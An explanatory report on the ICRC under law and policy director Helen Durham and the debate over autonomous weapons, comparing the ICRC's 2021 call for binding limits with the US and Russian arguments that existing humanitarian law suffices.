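# Helen Durham's ICRC and the states that opposed new law on autonomous weapons

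## Helen Durham, the ICRC and the call for limits

Helen Durham, an Australian lawyer, directed law and policy at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) from 2014 to 2022. During those years, governments debated autonomous weapons in Geneva. These weapons find and strike targets without a person choosing each one. The ICRC first asked states to agree on limits, and in 2021 it recommended new binding law. The United States, Russia and others resisted, arguing that the existing law of war was enough or that autonomy could help armies obey it.

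The ICRC is a neutral, Geneva-based humanitarian body with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect prisoners, civilians and the wounded in war. Its delegates visit detainees, carry messages between prisoners and their families, and negotiate safe passage for people trapped by fighting. It has also long helped prepare new rules of war, though only states can adopt them. "Neutrality is a trade-off for access," Durham told the South Sydney Herald. No war crimes tribunal can compel the ICRC to give evidence, and armies let its delegates into their prisons. Because the ICRC depends on the goodwill of armies, it has some reason to hesitate before telling them which weapons to give up. It took about ten years to move from first publicly raising concerns about autonomous weapons to calling for a treaty on them.

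### The weapons and the law

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person activates or launches it. The weapon's sensors collect data from the surroundings, and its software compares the data with a "target profile", a general pattern representing a type of target (ICRC, 2021). The weapon strikes when something fits the pattern. The user has chosen the pattern, and usually the area and the time window, but does not choose the particular target and may never know what it was.

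Missile defence on warships already works this way. The crew activates the system, and then sensors and software pick out an incoming missile and launch the interception. The ICRC (2016) listed the restrictions that seem to keep such systems under control: they have a single task, they fire mainly at objects, they run in autonomous mode only within a set area and period, and an operator can shut them off. A remote-controlled drone falls outside the definition because its operator picks the target and triggers the strike. Some armies use "sentry guns" at borders and bases that pick out human targets by themselves, but in 2021 the ICRC understood that a person still had to authorise each shot. A software upgrade or a change of doctrine could be enough to remove that step and bring the guns within the definition.

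According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), autonomous weapons still typically target missiles, radars and warships, and armies generally use them where there are no civilians. The ICRC worries about what will happen as those restrictions loosen. In his 2021 speech *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Peter Maurer, then ICRC president, gave the example of a weapon with a target profile meant for troop transports that encounters civilian buses of a similar shape. It starts hitting every bus over a wide area, and its user cannot stop it.

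International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, has three main rules on attacks. Distinction allows attackers to strike only military targets, which excludes civilians and fighters who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight because they have surrendered or are badly wounded. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including calling off an attack when the facts change. These duties fall on people, such as commanders, who can stand trial for violating them, and not on weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, also requires states that have joined the protocol to check the legality of each new weapon before using it, a process called a weapons review.

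States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. It had 121 states party in late 2015, according to the ICRC's *Meeting of States Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). Informal expert meetings began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts has continued the discussions since 2017. The group decides by consensus, so one state can block a text that every other state would accept.

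### Durham's own statements

Durham had worked on the law of war for the Australian Red Cross and the ICRC since 1996, with a period at a military law centre in between. She told LSJ, an Australian magazine for lawyers, that as director she led a department of 400 experts, including lawyers, former military officers and diplomats. She was the first woman in the post and the first Australian in the ICRC's directorate. She left in 2022 because ICRC directors can serve for only eight years.

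Durham's public record on autonomous weapons is thin. It starts in late 2013, before she joined the ICRC's leadership, when she chaired a panel at the Australian National University in Canberra for the launch of an issue of the *International Review of the Red Cross* on new technologies and warfare. She sat on the journal's editorial board. The ICRC's *Australia* (2013), a notice of the event, lists autonomous robots among the topics, along with non-lethal weapons, nanotechnologies and the conduct of weapons reviews, but quotes none of the speakers.

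As she prepared to move to Geneva, Durham told the South Sydney Herald that drones, nanotechnology and wars between very unequal sides were putting pressure on ideas about the laws of war. She said she was troubled by "the increasing disassociation between looking into the whites of people's eyes and killing". She did not mention autonomy, and her worry about remoteness applies to a drone pilot as much as to a self-triggering weapon.

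Helen Durham spoke briefly about autonomous weapons in 2016, in her closing remarks to a round table on weapons. The remarks appear in proceedings from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, Italy (IIHL, 2022). She listed autonomous weapons among the "huge and difficult" challenges for the future, together with outer space, explosive weapons in towns and the conduct of armed groups. She also passed on the participants' view that weapons reviews matter and that too few states carry them out. Because she was summing up two days of other people's talks, the remarks are weak evidence of what she herself wanted done.

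Durham's fullest statement is a keynote of 17 June 2019 titled "Black magic, zombies and dragons", which closed a conference on current issues in armed conflict, according to the Geneva Academy's *Black Magic, Zombies and Dragons* (2019). The text she published afterwards, the ICRC's *Black Magic*, has three parts. "Black magic", a phrase she took from a government minister in Papua New Guinea, is the power that humanitarian law gains when people believe in it. The "zombies" are people whom governments label terrorists and then treat as less than human. The "dragons" are new weapons. Durham had been watching *Game of Thrones*, and a scene of dragons burning a crowded city had made her think about the power of such weapons and "the degree of human control".

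In the dragons part, she named AI-enabled autonomous weapons as one of three areas of concern, alongside cyber warfare and decision-making systems. She wrote that major powers were investing heavily in military AI, and that an arms race could put new technology into use before anyone had fully weighed the risks. AI should "augment – not replace – human judgment". She repeated the ICRC's call for internationally agreed limits to ensure human control. Her wording is close to that of a paper on AI in armed conflict issued eleven days earlier, in which the ICRC also called for a "human-centred approach". Durham did not ask for a treaty or a ban on autonomous weapons, and she did not criticise any state by name. She also described worldwide consensus on new norms as "almost impossible" these days. She was referring to international law in general, but the remark fits a forum that works by consensus.

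Durham spent more of her public time on other weapons than on autonomous ones. In *ICRC Statement to the Seventh Meeting of States Parties*, she defended the treaty against cluster munitions in 2017 as "a remarkable success". The posts on her author page at the ICRC's blog deal with nuclear weapons, the arms trade, cyber operations, sexual violence and disability, and none of their titles refers to autonomous weapons. Looking back on her career for LSJ, she counted the treaty banning nuclear weapons among the highlights. She also said there that people can be cynical about efforts to ban landmines, but that "law can create a stigma around the use of those weapons", and that the effect builds over a long time. This is a reason to want a treaty even when some armies stay outside it, though she did not apply it to autonomous weapons.

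Most of the record therefore documents the ICRC's position rather than Durham's own views. Kathleen Lawand, who headed the arms unit, presented the ICRC's views in a London keynote in April 2016. Matilda Byrne (2021) sought the ICRC's perspective for a podcast in *Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, and her guest was Neil Davison of its Department of Law and Policy. The World Economic Forum's 2018 article *Algorithmic warfare is coming. Humans must retain control* uses the words "We at the International Committee of the Red Cross" and urges governments to agree on limits without delay. It is evidence of the ICRC's position, not of Durham's personal views. Maurer, not Durham, announced the ICRC's 2021 position. Her department was very probably involved in the work behind it, but the paper names no individual author, and her own part can only be inferred from the post she held.

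### From questions to a treaty, 2014 to 2021

The ICRC first publicly voiced concern about autonomous weapons in 2011. At the first CCW expert meeting, in May 2014, it mostly asked questions. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014) listed six of them for states, beginning with what the scope of the discussions should be.

In later documents the ICRC dates its call for "internationally agreed limits" to 2015, but its statement that April was more tentative. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), the ICRC told states that it was "not at this time calling for a ban, nor a moratorium", and that its thinking was still changing. It wanted them to consider the legal and ethical issues before developing or deploying the weapons further, and to work out what would make human control "meaningful or adequate". In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), the ICRC used firmer language, recording that it "has called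 on States to set limits on autonomy" and pressing them to focus future work on where those limits should lie.

At the second meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts, in April 2018, the ICRC stated in *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems* that the group's "overall purpose" was to agree limits. It said that law and ethics both required a minimum level of human control, and that a weapon beyond any human control would be unlawful by its very nature. Ethical concerns might "perhaps" rule out weapons that target people. In November, in a news release titled *Autonomous weapons*, the ICRC asked for "strong, practical and future-proof limits", again without specifying a treaty.

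The statement of 27 March 2019 came closest to the later position. The ICRC (2019) accepted that distinction, proportionality and precautions already limit autonomy to some degree, but said that they "do not provide all the answers". They leave open, for instance, how much supervision is required and how much unpredictability is acceptable. It said that better weapons reviews would help but could not replace international limits. The ICRC did not choose among the four options before states: a binding instrument, a political declaration, guidelines or a code of conduct, and better implementation of existing law. It said that all four needed the same groundwork on human control.

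It sketched two ways to write a control requirement. States could require direct or remote control over all weapons, with exceptions for some autonomous ones, or they could permit autonomy under meaningful human control and prohibit specific types. The 2021 recommendations look much more like the second approach.

Over the next two years the ICRC worked out which kinds of limits it had in mind, partly in a 2020 study with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). On 12 May 2021 it said that limits "should take the form of new legally binding rules", which would clarify how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and add to it where it falls short. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, a comment by Article 36, a group that campaigns for a treaty, called this "a significant development", as much for the structure of the proposed rules as for the demand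 itself.

| Date | What the ICRC asked of states | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Consider the issues before going further; define adequate human control | No ban or moratorium sought |
| April 2018 | Agree limits on autonomy; keep a minimum of human control | Left open |
| March 2019 | Agree what human control requires in practice | Left open, with new law as one option |
| May 2021 | Prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and regulate the rest | New binding rules |

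### The recommendations of May 2021

The ICRC made three recommendations:

1. **Prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.** These are weapons designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects.
2. **Prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.** The ban would cover any that armies design or use "to apply force against persons".
3. **Regulate all other autonomous weapons** through a combination of limits:
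   - on the type of target, for example only objects that are military by nature;
   - on how long, over what area and at what scale a weapon operates, so that a person can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack;
   - on the situation, for example only places without civilians or civilian objects;
   - on the link between human and machine, so that people can supervise effectively, step in in time and switch the weapon off.

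All three rest on the view that the law, and ethics more broadly, leave certain judgements to people, and that the process takes those judgements away from them.

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons so broadly that banning them all would take missile defences away from warships. Its third recommendation would instead allow weapons of that kind within limits. A ship's system that fires only at incoming missiles, far from civilian traffic and supervised by a crew that can stop it, would probably meet every condition on the list. The ICRC also did not object to digital technology in war as such. Maurer told the diplomats that armies could still use it to make weapons more precise or to support human decisions.

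The scope of the first prohibition depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". The ICRC says every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable, because the user never knows exactly what it will hit or when. The ban therefore needs a threshold, which the paper does not quantify. The paper's clearest example of a prohibited weapon is one that uses machine learning to change its own targeting criteria after launch. The second prohibition has a precedent in the treaty against anti-personnel mines, which also go off when a person triggers them. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no other autonomous weapons in use against people, so states would mostly have been giving up weapons they did not yet have.

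Crewed targets are harder to classify. Warships and tanks are objects, and the ICRC counts warships among the stable military targets that autonomous weapons already attack, but both have people inside. The most natural reading is that the third recommendation would cover a weapon that homes in on the ship, and the second would cover one that homes in on the sailors. The ICRC said that its ethical concerns apply to every autonomous weapon that endangers people and are most acute where people are the direct target. It left the exact scope of the prohibitions for further discussion with states.

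## The legal argument over whether existing rules are enough

The ICRC, the United States and Russia all agreed that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and in 2019 the states in Geneva made this the first of eleven guiding principles. Moyes (2019), writing for Article 36, thought the principle added nothing in itself, because that law governs any weapon used in armed conflict. The dispute was over what the law requires of a commander who switches on such a weapon, and whether states need to write the answer into a treaty.

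### The ICRC's legal case

The ICRC's reasoning in 2021 comes down to five steps:

1. The rules on attacks require people to make judgements about particular situations.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.
3. The user can therefore obey the rules only if limits on the weapon and its use make the effects foreseeable. Existing law already implies such limits, and it bans weapons that can never meet them.
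4. States disagree about what the limits are, and existing law leaves some ethical questions open.
5. States should therefore fix the limits in new binding rules.

Whether a lorry is a lawful target depends on the situation. It may be one while it carries enemy soldiers and a civilian object an hour later, and an identical lorry on the next road may never have carried a soldier. People are even harder to classify. The ICRC later gave the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He loses his protection from attack during the theft if he is taking the weapons to help the enemy, but keeps it if he wants them for himself. A sensor could record the same movements in both cases.

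A commander using an autonomous weapon has to make these judgements when activating it, and the facts may change before it strikes. The risk is greater when the operation lasts longer, covers a larger area, involves more strikes or takes place near more civilian activity.

The case for a treaty depends on the last two steps, which are only partly legal arguments. A sceptic can reply that if the law already forbids the worst weapons, armies simply need to obey it. The ICRC answered that binding rules would bring certainty, and that without them new practices might weaken the protections people have now.

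### Ethics and the Martens Clause

The ICRC also made an argument that applies even if a weapon can comply with the law. It convened independent experts for two days in August 2017 and published its conclusions the next spring in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). One concern was human agency, which requires that a decision to kill come from a person whose intention connects directly to what the weapon then does. Another was dignity, because it matters how someone is killed as well as whether they are. The ICRC also said that people cannot pass moral responsibility to software. In 2021 it added that a soldier may hold fire even when the law would allow a shot, and that a machine process removes this chance of restraint.

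These objections would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. The main ethical argument on the other side is that more precise weapons might kill fewer people by mistake. Someone who judges weapons only by their results will not find the dignity argument persuasive. An artillery barrage may also leave its victims little dignity, though a person has at least chosen where the shells will land.

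The ICRC used the Martens Clause, which first appeared in an 1899 treaty, to connect ethics with law. Under the clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people whom no specific treaty covers. The ICRC concluded that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty bans it. It acknowledged a debate over whether the clause is a binding test or only an ethical guide. It also cited opinion polls suggesting general opposition to autonomous weapons as a possible sign of the public conscience, though polls are weak support for a legal rule.

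The United States, in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), instead read the clause as codifying an old practice of falling back on basic principles, such as military necessity and distinction, where no specific rule applies. It reasoned that if a new technology protects civilians better, using it is probably more ethical than refusing to. On this reading, the principles could count in favour of autonomy.

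The ICRC's recommendation to ban autonomous weapons that target people rests more on ethics than on law. The ICRC listed ethical considerations first among its grounds, and its legal reasoning did not quite justify a ban. It found it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which using such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, but a lawyer could still imagine exceptions. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons has a firmer legal basis, because customary law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

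### The American case

The United States, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), called the law of war "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. Like the ICRC, it held that legal duties fall on people, not machines. But it concluded from this that people must be able to use a weapon in a way that respects the rules, not that the weapon itself must tell a soldier from a civilian or weigh civilian harm against military gain. The US pointed out that armies have fired homing missiles for many years, and the law has never required the missiles to make legal decisions.

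This is a good reply to the claim that autonomous weapons are unlawful because software cannot understand the law, but it does not answer the ICRC, which doubts whether the commander can make the required judgement without knowing what the weapon will hit.

According to the United States, armies carry out their duties through weapons reviews, testing and training. Its main instrument for this is Directive 3000.09, a 2012 Department of Defense policy. As the United States described the policy in 2018, senior officials had to review any weapon that used autonomy in a new way before formal development and again before fielding. Testers had to try the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures. Operators had to train on it, and its controls had to give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon also had to finish its attacks within the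 time the commander intended, or stop or ask for new instructions. The US also conducts legal reviews, although it has not joined Additional Protocol I and does not regard the review duty in its Article 36 as customary law.

American reviewers apply a lower threshold than the ICRC would. The United States asks whether people can use a weapon lawfully "under any set of circumstances", and in particular in the way the military intends. The ICRC asks whether people can use it lawfully in all normal or expected circumstances. If the military expects to use a weapon both at sea, where it works safely, and in towns, where it does not, the weapon would fail the ICRC's test but might pass the American one. The US would leave the problem in towns to whoever plans operations there.

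The US also measures the care commanders owe civilians by "the general practice of States" and the common standards of the military profession. This supports the ICRC's fear of erosion, because if armies gradually accept looser use of autonomous weapons, the legal standard for that use could loosen too.

### "Human judgment" or "human control"

Directive 3000.09 required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level varies with the weapon, the task and the kind of fighting. For example, a computer can aim at an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a human gunner.

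The US preferred "judgment" to "control" because a person can have one without the other. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike a machine recommends has full control of the weapon but exercises little judgment. Conversely, an American anti-crash system takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and then hands it back, which is what the pilot would want. The US concluded that control should not be "an end in itself".

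The button example is a valid objection to any rule that requires only a human click, but the ICRC's recommendations had asked for more than that. A weakness of the American standard is that the word "appropriate" gives outsiders very little to check.

The US and ICRC positions are closer than their wording suggests. The US wanted machines to carry out the commander's intent, while the ICRC wanted a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between the user's intent and the consequences of a specific attack. They differ on how specific the intent has to be.

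### Targets the operator did not know about

In *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), the United States described three ways to use autonomy. A missile can home in on a target that an operator has picked. Sensors can help an operator decide what to strike. A weapon can also select and attack targets the operator did not know of when switching it on, as a vehicle's defences do when they shoot down an incoming rocket. The US compared this last use to laying anti-tank mines in a mountain pass without knowing which tanks will come.

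In its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the United States proposed that the Group of Governmental Experts record this use as consistent with humanitarian law, subject to conditions drawn from the three rules on attacks:

- **Distinction.** The commander uses the weapon in an area that is itself a military target, or means it to hit only military targets and has a weapon reliable enough to do so.
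- **Proportionality.** The expected civilian harm is not excessive. The commander estimates it from, among other things, the civilians likely to be in the area, how well the weapon picks its targets, and the precautions taken.
- **Precautions.** The commander takes feasible steps, which may include warnings, monitoring, and munitions that destroy or disable themselves.

This practice worries the ICRC, yet both sides would allow a warship to defend itself this way. The ICRC would turn such considerations into fixed limits, while the US would leave them to the commander's judgment at the time. The comparison with mines does not clearly help the American side either. The ICRC regards mines as crude autonomous weapons, and states decided they needed special rules for them. Most states later banned anti-personnel mines, which are set off by people.

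The United States argued against new standards on the practical ground that technology would soon make them obsolete. A design that would be indiscriminate if built today might in future spare more civilians than the alternatives. This objection has little force against the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, because that ban depends on what people can understand and foresee, and would stop covering a technology once they understood it well enough. The objection is stronger against the proposed ban on targeting people, which would apply however good the sensors became.

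### Russia's reasons

Russia reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. While the US stressed that armies had used autonomy for decades, Russia maintained that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist yet. Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations* (2017) quotes a Russian paper from that November, in which Russia called "the lack of working samples" the main problem in the discussion. But Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, told Defense One that Russian companies seemed to be racing to build such weapons. Russia also warned that restrictions might hold back civilian technology, since civilian and military systems share the same components.

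Russia (2018) wanted the talks to cover only future systems with advanced artificial intelligence, and to leave out the highly automated weapons that armies already had. It doubted that anyone could devise criteria for "significant" human control. In *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019), Russia proposed a definition limited to unmanned equipment "other than ordnance" that works without any operator involvement. Read literally, this would exclude a munition that circles over an area and picks its own target, which the ICRC counts as an autonomous weapon.

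Russia accepted human control in principle, whereas the US objected to the term. Russia wanted each state to choose its own methods of control, and wanted a system's controls to let an operator "or the upper-level control system" change its mode or deactivate it. That wording seems to leave open whether the intervention must come from a person.

Russia made the fullest case for relying on existing law four months after the ICRC's recommendations. In *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), it held that this law was sufficient without adaptation, and it opposed both a treaty negotiated in the group and a moratorium. It wrote that humanity and public conscience could not be the "sole sufficient condition" for banning a weapon, which directly opposes the ICRC's ethical argument. It considered "meaningful human control" generally irrelevant to the law and thought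 the notion risked politicising the discussion. Russia has joined Additional Protocol I and wanted more states to do the same, but it saw no need for a common procedure for weapons reviews.

In the same paper, Russia accepted that limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, duration and area of use could make it more predictable and help armies obey the law. It therefore agreed with much of the ICRC's third recommendation as good practice, but objected to making it binding. Three years later, Russia (2024) still maintained that the law did not need adapting.

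### The United Kingdom, Israel and Australia

British officials define autonomy much more narrowly than the ICRC does. Under their definition, no existing weapon counts as autonomous, according to Seminar's *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC's definition already covers the missile defences on warships. British and ICRC statements about autonomous weapons may therefore refer to different machines.

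The ICRC lists the United Kingdom and Australia among ten states that take the general view that proportionality depends on the military advantage of an attack "as a whole", not strike by strike. If a weapon circled for several hours and hit a number of targets, a broad version of this view would let a commander weigh the gain from the entire operation against the civilian harm. The ICRC would allow this where the strikes serve one military aim, such as disabling an air-defence network, but would otherwise require each strike to be justified separately. It also lists a 2022 paper by Australia and other states among those that deal with ethical concerns.

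Israel is a party to the CCW, whose members endorsed the 2019 principles, so it too accepted that humanitarian law applies. But governments with different aims could agree to that principle, so Israel's acceptance does not by itself show whether it thought the existing rules were enough.

### The buses

Maurer's example of the buses shows how the two readings apply to the same facts. A commander has activated a weapon that mistakes civilian buses for troop transports, and has no way to switch it off.

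In the ICRC's view, the commander may have broken existing law before the weapon hits a bus. The ICRC has since written that activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected to trigger" it, or if the commander does not know what else might trigger it.

The American papers do not discuss the buses, but their conditions suggest the same conclusion. A weapon that regularly mistakes buses for troop transports is not reliable enough to direct force at military targets. The United States wrote that if a missile's autonomous function struck civilian objects at random, the missile would appear to be prohibited outright. Directive 3000.09 would also have required a way to deactivate the weapon. A commander who knew of the fault and launched the weapon anyway would be responsible for the result.

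In another version of the case, tests showed that the weapon very rarely mistakes a bus for a transport, intelligence reported little civilian traffic, and the weapon still destroys a bus. The United States would judge the commander on the information available at the time, and it holds that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". The ICRC's legal test also depends on what the user could reasonably foresee, so this commander might pass it too. The ICRC's proposed treaty would probably have prevented the launch, however. It would restrict the area of use, require a way to switch the weapon off, and keep such weapons away from places with civilians, and nobody would need to reconstruct what the commander knew to apply these limits.

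The two sides differ most over errors that a commander expects. When estimating civilian harm, the US considers how reliably the weapon has picked the right targets. It therefore seems that a large enough military advantage could outweigh a small known error rate. On the ICRC's reading, if buses can reasonably be expected to set off the weapon, the attack is indiscriminate and no military advantage can justify it. The ICRC has not said how rare an error must be to no longer count as reasonably expected, so its test also depends on judgement.

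### The restatement of October 2025

In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC made its case again, this time on law alone. It set aside ethical concerns, the Martens Clause and the problem of accountability, and went through the rules on attacks one at a time.

The ICRC's most important argument was that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, because that is the last moment at which a person can make the assessments the law requires. It acknowledged that views differ. The United States had written in 2019 that the rules apply to attacks, and that merely activating a weapon "might not constitute an 'attack' at all". On the ICRC's view, the user must be satisfied at activation that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. Only targets whose status is unlikely to change can meet that standard, which usually includes warships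 but excludes a civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed.

The ICRC also strengthened the legal argument against using autonomous weapons to target people. The law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC reasoned that swarms of weapons that cannot recognise when soldiers are surrendering or wounded could break that rule, because they would keep striking soldiers who were already out of the fight. It also argued that the duty to take precautions may require a commander to choose an ordinary weapon if that would allow someone to call off the strike or warn civilians.

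The ICRC went further on machine learning, concluding that weapons whose behaviour can change after launch, and some swarms, would probably be indiscriminate by nature because a commander could predict their effects only as probabilities. This conclusion is open to challenge because commanders already rely on probabilities when they fire artillery. An American reviewer would want to see test results before accepting that a learning system is fundamentally different.

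The ICRC conceded that rigorous weapons reviews should already impose many of the limits it wants. But it did not accept reviews as a substitute for a treaty, because each state conducts its own and states disagree about what the law requires.

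## The factual argument over whether autonomy reduces civilian harm

The United States expects autonomy to make attacks more precise and so spare civilians, while the ICRC expects it to make the effects of attacks harder to foresee. Both could be right, because a weapon may make fewer mistakes than a soldier and still be hard to predict. A proper test would compare how often autonomous weapons and people mistake civilians for targets in the same conditions, and how many civilians each encounters. The main papers on both sides contain no such comparison, so both sides rely on less direct evidence.

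### Examples from military practice

The United States made its fullest case in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks that April. The paper describes five ways autonomy might protect civilians, mostly with examples of equipment that armies already had or were developing. Few of the examples are autonomous weapons as the ICRC defines them, and the paper gives no error rates for people doing the same jobs.

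| Way of sparing civilians | Examples | Autonomous weapon? | Comparison offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions that destroy or disable themselves | Mines, anti-aircraft rounds | Mines are, rounds are not | None with people |
| Awareness of civilians | AI that searches surveillance video | No, it informs people | Analysts can search more video; no error rates |
| Estimates of an attack's effects | Software that predicts damage to civilians | No, it informs people | Minutes instead of hours or days; nothing on accuracy |
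| Precise engagement | Homing missiles, guided bombs, sensor-fused munitions | Sensor-fused munitions are, most others are not | Laser-guided bombs against earlier bombs |
| Less need for immediate fire in self-defence | Scout robots, gunfire detectors, defences against rockets | Only the rocket defences | None measured |

The paper's best comparison concerns the Thanh Hoa bridge, a supply route in the Vietnam War. American aircraft attacked it for seven years, in hundreds of sorties, before a handful of new laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Accurate bombs needed fewer attempts, and fewer bombs usually means less danger to people nearby. But people chose the target for both kinds of bomb, so the example does not show whether a machine would choose targets well. Neither does the example of an air-to-air missile that uses its own radar to find the aircraft its operator meant to hit. The ICRC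 does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that someone has already picked.

Apart from mines, the weapons on the American list that are most clearly autonomous are the CBU-105 and C-RAM. The CBU-105 is a bomb that releases smaller munitions, which use sensors to find and attack tanks and armoured vehicles. The US compared it with weapons that scatter unguided munitions, and it is probably safer for civilians than those. The US did not compare it with a guided bomb aimed at a vehicle that a pilot has identified.

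C-RAM is a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The US reasoned that soldiers under fire have little time to take precautions, and that such a defence gives them time to consider their response. This is a good argument for autonomy against projectiles, and the ICRC's recommended restrictions would probably leave room for it. Scout robots also reduce the pressure to shoot by letting soldiers stay further from the enemy, but a remote-controlled robot would do that just as well.

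Self-destruction protects civilians by limiting how long a munition stays dangerous, so it is as much an argument for restricting weapons as for giving them more autonomy. The ICRC now wants a treaty to require it where necessary.

The two sides also partly agree about software that supports commanders' decisions. In Swissinfo's *We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons* (2024), the ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds accepted that AI could help commanders obey the law in cities by providing them with information about civilian infrastructure and population. She warned of bias and gaps in the data, and said that people had once claimed chemical weapons and drones would make war more humane too.

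The United States wrote the paper to persuade other governments to encourage the technology rather than "stigmatize or ban" it, and none of its examples is a failure. American policy requires realistic testing of new weapons, so the US military probably has error rates for some of them, but the paper doesn't include any.

### Failures of prediction and machine vision

In June 2018 the ICRC met independent experts in robotics and AI for two days in Geneva. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (ICRC, 2019) draws on those discussions and further research, but its conclusions are the ICRC's own.

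The ICRC distinguished reliability (how rarely a system fails) from predictability (how well the user can tell what it will do in a particular situation). A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target, can be very reliable at detecting a certain type of radar, but its user does not know which radar it will hit or whether civilians will be nearby. Better sensors would make such a weapon more reliable but not more predictable in either respect.

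Machine vision adds other problems. The ICRC granted that algorithms could sort test images faster and more accurately than people. But an algorithm that has learned from pictures of cats on chairs may recognize cats only on chairs, or mistake a chair for a cat. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that an algorithm classified as a rifle. Others put small stickers on a stop sign, and a recognition system of the kind used in self-driving cars read it as a speed limit sign. On a battlefield, the enemy would constantly try to cause such errors.

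Developers also have to balance two kinds of error, because a system adjusted to report fewer false targets may miss more real ones. Self-driving cars have braked for hazards that did not exist, and in 2018 one failed to identify a pedestrian and killed her. Testing cannot cover every situation, and it is unclear how well a reading such as "94% pedestrian" predicts the system's performance on another street.

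This is good evidence that accuracy on test images may not carry over to war. It does not show that machines do worse than soldiers, because the ICRC gave no error rates for soldiers either. The examples are from 2018 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how often current systems fail. Most autonomous weapons then in use followed simple rules and did not rely on machine learning.

### The Stockholm workshop

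The ICRC and SIPRI held a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019 on what human control would involve in practice. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe a split among the experts. Some thought that better technology would eventually reduce the need for users to control a weapon during an attack. Others thought that the law required human judgement however good the technology became. In practice, both groups accepted three kinds of control, which resemble the limits that the ICRC recommended in 2021:

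- limits on the weapon's use, including a fail-safe that shuts it down if something goes wrong;
- control of the environment, for example by keeping civilian ships out of a zone or fencing off an area on land;
- human supervision.

The participants worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air, changing details such as the presence of civilians and the quality of the sensors. No single combination of controls suited every case. For example, longer missions needed tighter limits on targets and area.

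Each control can fail. Armies fenced and marked minefields, but this did not protect civilians well enough. People are also bad at supervising machines that usually work. American Patriot air defences hit friendly forces twice in Iraq in 2003, and a Patriot commander described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, under which running robots safely takes one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. One drone with one payload would need three people, and a swarm of 20 such drones would need 41. Armies that want swarms in order to save on personnel are unlikely to accept that ratio.

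People can also trust a machine too little. The study's example is from 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The study lists this among accidents in which operators ignored or overrode an air-defence system. The case gives some support to the American view that more human involvement does not always protect civilians.

The accidents are stronger evidence than the fictional attacks, which had no measured results. The findings are the authors' own, not a consensus of the participants. Since the ICRC helped produce the study, the study is not independent support for the ICRC's position.

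### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, a sensor mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones, and a crew doing the same job mistakes 2%. On a road with 1,000 civilian vehicles, the sensor wrongly flags 10 and the crew wrongly flags 20. The American claim holds here, because the sensor makes half as many mistakes.

In a place with only 10 civilian vehicles, the same sensor wrongly flags 0.1 on average, or one vehicle in every ten missions. Replacing the crew with the sensor halves the number of mistakes, but moving from the busy road to the quiet place divides it by 100, so the crew in the quiet place, with 0.2 mistakes, makes far fewer than the sensor on the busy road. Mistakes also increase with time. If 10 civilian vehicles pass every hour, the sensor wrongly flags an average of 0.1 in one hour and 10 in 100 hours. The ICRC's concern about place and time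 therefore holds even if the sensor is better than the crew.

The share of strikes that hit civilians can also be much higher than the 1% error rate. If the busy road also carries 10 military vehicles and the sensor recognises them all, 10 of the 20 vehicles it flags are civilian. With the same 10 military vehicles in the quiet place, only about 1% of the flagged vehicles would be civilian. A crew that recognised every military vehicle would do worse than the sensor on the busy road, where 20 of the 30 vehicles it flagged would be civilian.

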